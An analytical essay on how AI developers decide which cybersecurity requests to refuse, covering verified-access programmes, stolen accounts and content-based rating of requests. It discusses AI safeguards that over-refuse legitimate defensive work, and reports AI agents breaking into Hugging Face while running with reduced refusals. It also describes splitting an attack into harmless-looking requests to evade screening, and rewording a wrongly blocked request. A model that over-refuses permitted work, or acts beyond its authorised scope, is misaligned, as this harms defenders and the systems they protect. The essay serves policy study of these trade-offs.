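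| When attackers get the ability | Restriction doesn't slow patching | Restriction halves the patching rate for six months |
|---|---|---|
| After six months, because of the restriction | 131,000 | 266,000 |
| Immediately, from another source | 500,000 | 734,000 |

Without any restriction, the total would be 500,000. If the restriction keeps attackers from getting the ability, it is worthwhile even though it halves the patching rate. If attackers already have the ability from another source, the restriction can't reduce the total and may raise it by almost half.

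Patching could also stay slow after the restriction's protection ends. Attackers may start using the open-weight model as soon as it appears, while the owner of a small website keeps asking the same chatbot and being refused. If the rate stays at 10%, the 266,000 in the table rises to 531,000, which is slightly worse than with no restriction.

The example favors the restriction by assuming that a patch exists on the first day. If the software's makers need two months to write one, owners have only four months to install it, and 41,000 systems are still exposed even at the faster rate. By early November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so for many flaws a six-month lead could pass without a patch. If the restriction also keeps the model from the software's makers, they may not know what to fix.

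Publishing the patch can also end the lead early, because an attacker who can study it no longer needs a model that can find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Withholding the ability to find flaws therefore protects systems mainly before the patch comes out. After that, the lead lasts only if attackers' models can't build an exploit from the patch.

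In September, Martin reported a record rate of patching, which is some evidence that defenders used their lead in 2026. Attacks had not risen to match by then, though attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models. Attacks did rise in the autumn, but the rise involved no new capability, so it doesn't show that the lead had run out.

### Ordinary abilities and frontier abilities

A developer should therefore treat abilities that many models have differently from those that only the strongest have. In Anthropic's own test, weaker and open-weight models identified the same flaws that Amazon's report on Fable 5 described, so finding them did not take one of the strongest models. Uren argues that "straightforward, workaday hacking" no longer needs the strongest models, and thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. Refusing to help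 with tasks that many models can do slows defenders and withholds little from attackers.

Refusing ordinary requests still helps if g is above zero. If a free model is as good as the commercial one and three in ten attackers give up, the figures used earlier imply that refusing lowers an attacker's average chance of success by 2.4 percentage points. Supporters of refusals can reasonably say that this adds up over thousands of attackers, but defenders give up too. An attacker who expects to make money has a reason to look for another model, while a site owner who wanted help may put off a chore. For requests that defenders make often, such as fixing a known flaw, refusing probably harms defenders more than it hinders attackers. The balance could be different for a request to run a complete attack, because few defenders need that.

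Two frontier models recently solved AISI's hardest practice network. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. If open-weight models take another six months to match this ability, refusing such help to the public now could give defenders useful time.

Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. This is a good argument against expecting a restriction to last, but a weaker one against a temporary restriction, which may provide some of the time needed to secure systems. Moussouris objects that the bugs still exist even if a model's guardrails make them harder to find. She is right, and in the example all the benefit comes from the patches that people install during the delay. If patching stopped, attackers would find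 the same 100,000 systems open six months later.

The boundary also moves as other developers catch up, so a developer that never revisits its rules will end up refusing mostly ordinary requests.

### One developer or all of them

When only one developer's models refuse, the attacker's best substitute is usually another company's leading model, not an open-weight one. In the earlier example, b rises from 8% to 10%, and attackers who switch lose nothing. The government's June order had this weakness. It covered Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching flaws, CyberScoop reported.

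If all the leading developers refuse, attackers have to fall back on open-weight models and lose whatever help those models can't give. This is the best reply to a developer who says that refusing is pointless because a competitor will answer, since every competitor could say the same and then nobody would refuse.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have shown some restraint too. In August, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity. One open-weight release is enough to end a joint restriction on whatever the model can do, and AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw it.

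Defenders also suffer more when every developer refuses than when only one does. Someone Claude refuses can now try GPT, but Moussouris warns that all American developers are under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails so that the government doesn't single them out. If they all do, defenders will have to fall back on open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, and many of them can't run one. Developers who want to agree on what to refuse therefore have good reason to limit the agreement to abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

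## Giving vetted defenders more help than everyone else

Verified access lets a developer give vetted defenders more help than everyone else. The vetting is meant to lower the share of requests that come from attackers (q in the break-even rule) among the people who get the extra help.

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests to test exploits, 100 of them from attackers, so q is 1%. It opens a verified programme that accepts half of the defenders' requests and five of the attackers'. Inside the programme, attackers send 5 of the 4,955 requests, or 0.1%. In the first worked example, answering was better only if attackers sent less than about 0.28% of requests. So in this example the developer should refuse requests from the mixed group but can answer those from the verified one.

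Outside the programme, attackers now send 1.9% of requests, almost twice the original share, because so many defenders have moved into the programme. That gives the developer a reason to be stricter with the public, which would leave defenders who didn't apply or weren't accepted with less help. The looser model may also be more useful to attackers who get into the programme. If it raised s, the extra chance that an attack succeeds, from 5 to 15 percentage points, the threshold would fall to 0.09%. Even the verified group would then be slightly too risky, unless the model also helped its defenders more.

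Vetting may put off some attackers who could pass, since someone who has handed over a passport is easier to find afterwards.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

In April 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By then many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

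Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a hardware key, a small physical device that confirms a login. It also considers what they want to do and how much they could strengthen security more broadly, so passing the identity check doesn't guarantee a place.

An organisation's administrator applies for access and may have to verify the business. Red needs separate approval. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Red members must use single sign-on, which puts all staff logins under the organisation's control. By default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber, the newest restricted model, only from internet addresses on an approved list.

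Blue removes the system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the model's trained refusals, and Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version responded to advanced security requests in an internal test.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
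| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers requests such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting around a login, and turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user wants complete code for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's permission prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Of the four versions, only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Someone repairing a program would rarely need such a tool, and OpenAI doesn't list ordinary patching among the test's tasks, so the results don't mean that the public model refuses 98.5% of defenders.

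Removing the screening system barely changes the result in the first two rows, so the model's own training accounts for nearly all the refusals of these requests. Blue may still be useful for malware analysis, incident response and testing patches, which OpenAI recommends it for, but OpenAI has published no completion rate for that work.

Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Blue fixes the gap that left Hugging Face's team without a leading model during the intrusion there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue would help a team in that position only if the team already had access when the attack began.

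The test also measures how willing a model is to help, not how skilled it is. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but OpenAI says it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote shorter reports.

By November, Blue didn't cover OpenAI's newest models. Its approved users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their public safeguards for everyone outside Red. An independent researcher therefore has to choose between the newest model and one that refuses less.

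Members may use the models only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI monitors their use. The looser behaviour is off by default, and some requests fail even under Red.

Vetting the user also doesn't make an AI agent safe. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier while running with reduced refusals. OpenAI now encourages members to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its newest restricted model to stay within the scope researchers set.

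### Anthropic's Glasswing and the three tiers

Anthropic began by choosing the defenders itself. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and to 150 more in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said that a wider release would need safeguards it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built them either. Hand-picking about 200 organisations probably keeps q very low, but it leaves out almost every defender.

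A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The waits in the table are Anthropic's targets as of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Maximum users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is exploitable | No default limit | Two days |
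| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

To get Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach Claude, at least every seven days. Anthropic doesn't list proof of past security work as a requirement for this tier, so an attacker with a clean identity and a plausible story might be approved.

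Red Team Access is much harder to get. An established testing firm can show either a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability, and a company's own attack team needs evidence such as professional certificates. Both must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic explained in October that Glasswing members move into that tier for current models without a new review.

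Some uses stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work by mistake. It keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default people review alerts from its automated systems.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic believes the real total is at least five times higher. Trusted defenders can find many flaws with these models, but many reported flaws still have no patch, and Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

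### What the checks cost and whom they miss

Neither company has published how many people have applied, how many it has refused or how many are waiting. OpenAI's "thousands of individuals" described a plan, and Anthropic had selected the 200 organisations in Glasswing. We therefore can't calculate what share of defenders these programmes reach, but their rules give some idea of who will struggle to get in.

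A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but long during an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over groups of servers in less time. Companies that use Mythos through some cloud providers wait about five more business days after approval. A large security team can apply before it needs help, but the owner of a small website probably won't think to apply until something has gone wrong.

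Data retention is another obstacle. An organisation may not want an AI company to store its source code or a log full of customers' details. Anthropic requires retention unless the organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The company is building a system that will let eligible customers keep the data on cloud servers they control. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from retention, which organisations have to request separately.

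Small security firms face strict paperwork for their size. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of client work. A consultant working alone can't meet the two-tester requirement. Even with Defense Access, a freelancer who repairs clients' websites needs further approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week.

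OpenAI lets Daybreak members use the models for customers only through a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare among the partners. The partners use the models on their customers' behalf, and the customers get no direct access. This could help thousands of companies without each one having to be vetted, although it does little for those that can't afford a security provider.

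Volunteer maintainers of open-source software have better options. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also created a $35 million fund of usage credits, part of which supports open-source developers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Maintainers can apply for subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model. Money doesn't solve the maintainers' main problem, which is finding time to review the reports they already have.

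The programmes are least suited to an ordinary developer who finds a single flaw. Anthropic intends Defense Access for people who regularly do security work, and says that nobody needs it to review code or patch a known issue. That is true only if the public model doesn't refuse those requests by mistake. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the public models' safeguards "block most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. A developer whose request is wrongly blocked has to seek help through a process designed for security professionals.

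Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries. The countries named in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* are mostly wealthy US allies, along with India. A hospital elsewhere may run the same software as one in Australia, but will have to wait for someone else to find the flaws.

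Verified users can lose access through no fault of their own. On 19 August several people wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished overnight. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a "limited set" of users, who would have to verify themselves again. Some then failed the new check, and at least one could no longer start it after three attempts. OpenAI later called the removals its own error, but its support staff can't overturn or explain a verification decision.

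These complaints come from people who had a problem, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user wrote that OpenAI's programme had rejected them after they passed its identity check, but that Anthropic had approved them instantly. Anthropic also expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

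### Stolen accounts and borrowed access

A developer vets the person who opens an account, but someone else may end up using it, even when very few organisations are approved. In April 2026, when Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

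Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic began locking some users out of their accounts in August because malware had stolen their login sessions. These were Claude accounts in general, but the method could also work against verified ones. A stolen session lets a thief take over after the real user has logged in, so a hardware key that protects the login may not help.

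A few stolen accounts can matter a lot, because q counts requests rather than people. Suppose thieves control 10 of 10,000 verified accounts and use automated tools to send 50 times as many requests from each as a typical member sends. Attackers then control 0.1% of the accounts but send almost 5% of the programme's requests, far above the 0.28% threshold in the first worked example. Monitoring accounts for sudden changes in behaviour may therefore keep q lower than a stricter initial check would.

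Short-lived keys also limit the damage from theft. In the case Anthropic described, criminals used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks. Replacing the key every seven days would have cut them off within a week, unless they stole the next one too. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access.

Neither the Mythos group nor the August thefts show an attacker using a verified account to break into a system. Such a case might not become public, and the expanded programmes are only a few months old.

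### A developer with one broken login

Suppose the developer of a small online shop learns that customers can get into each other's accounts. When a customer logs in, the site stores their customer number in a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. The site doesn't check whether the number has been changed, so customer 1041 can change it to 1042 and see someone else's orders. The developer pastes the login code into a chatbot and asks it to fix the flaw.

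OpenAI and Anthropic both allow people to use their public models for patching, so the developer doesn't need verified access to get this help if the safeguards work as intended.

But a safeguard might block the request by mistake, perhaps because the code and the question are about getting into other people's accounts. The developer could reword the request or use an older model, which would probably be good enough for a flaw this simple. Applying for Defense Access would require a paid plan, a photo ID, and a description of security work that the developer doesn't normally do. It would also take about two days, which adds about two percentage points to the risk of attack at the 1% daily risk assumed earlier. OpenAI's Blue tier would require a hardware key, and GPT-6.2 Astra would still have the safeguards that blocked the request.

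Vetting can also approve the wrong person. A verified user might have stolen the login code from another shop, and checking their passport wouldn't show who owns it.

### Judging the request by its content

A developer could instead ignore who the user claims to be and consider only what the answer would do. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the AI security company Irregular, proposes a way to do this. Irregular gave three leading models two prompts that asked for identical actions but stated different intentions, and all three models refused one and answered the other. Liars can exploit that inconsistency. It can also hurt honest users, as it did when students in the defence competition mentioned that they had permission.

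Under Irregular's framework, experts rate a request as low, moderate or high on five questions. The middle column below gives their approximate ratings for the two prompts, which asked for a way to extract passwords and other secrets from a cloud system and delete the logs. The ratings for the login repair are illustrative.

| Question | Extracting secrets and deleting logs | Repairing the shop's login |
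|---|---|---|
| How much of an attack would the answer carry out? | A meaningful part | Low |
| How much harm could an attacker do with it? | Moderate | Low |
| How much expertise would the answer contain? | Low to moderate | Low |
| How much would it improve the user's defences? | Little | High |
| How often do legitimate users ask for this? | Rarely | Often |

The model's developer then chooses a rule for combining the ratings. Under a very strict rule, the model answers only if the possible harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse the request for secrets but help with the login repair, and the shop's developer wouldn't have to prove anything or wait.

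The ratings roughly estimate the quantities in the break-even rule. The first three relate to A, the loss from helping an attacker. The fourth relates to D, the loss that helping a defender prevents, and the last is weak evidence about q. But the framework doesn't separately rate whether an attacker could get the same answer elsewhere, which can change the threshold more than anything else.

The text of the login request also doesn't show how widely the code is used. If the same lines came from a login library that thousands of websites use, an attacker who learned about the flaw could do far more harm. Under the strict rule, the model would then refuse to repair the code, even for the library's own maintainers, whose patch would protect all those sites. Irregular acknowledges that such a strict policy would block many useful defensive requests. A looser policy would help the maintainers,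 but also anyone else who pasted in the library's public code.

The framework isn't ready to run inside a chatbot, because human experts assign the ratings and a developer would have to train a classifier to imitate them. It also rates each prompt separately. An attacker could ask for the repair, then an explanation of how the old code failed, then a program that sends altered cookies, and each request might look harmless. Irregular says developers also need to monitor the whole sequence of requests.

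### Giving the patch and withholding the exploit

The model could also repair the login but refuse to write a program that breaks into accounts. This compromise withholds almost nothing here, because anyone who reads that the new code no longer relies on the customer number can work out that changing the number gets past the old code.

The compromise keeps more from attackers when an exploit is hard to build. The tests on published patches showed that triggering a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. In those cases, refusing to write the full exploit would leave an attacker with more work to do.

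Testing the repair is harder to help with safely. The shop's developer should send an altered cookie to the new code and check that the site rejects it, but the same test works as an exploit against the old code. A model that refuses to write the test leaves the developer with an unchecked patch, while writing it would give an attacker a working exploit.

A tool might avoid this problem by running the test itself. It could attack a private copy of the program, repair it, attack it again, and give the user only the patch and the test result, without the working exploit. Anthropic has started accepting applications for a similar kind of product, in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

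An attacker could still submit somebody else's code and learn about the flaw from the patch, so the service would need to check that the user controls the program. For an open-source project, it could simply ask the user to add a particular file to the official repository. The shop's code is private, so the service could ask the developer to put the file on the shop's website instead. The developer would also have to supply a working copy of the shop, including its database, and someone who looks after the site without help may not know how to make one.
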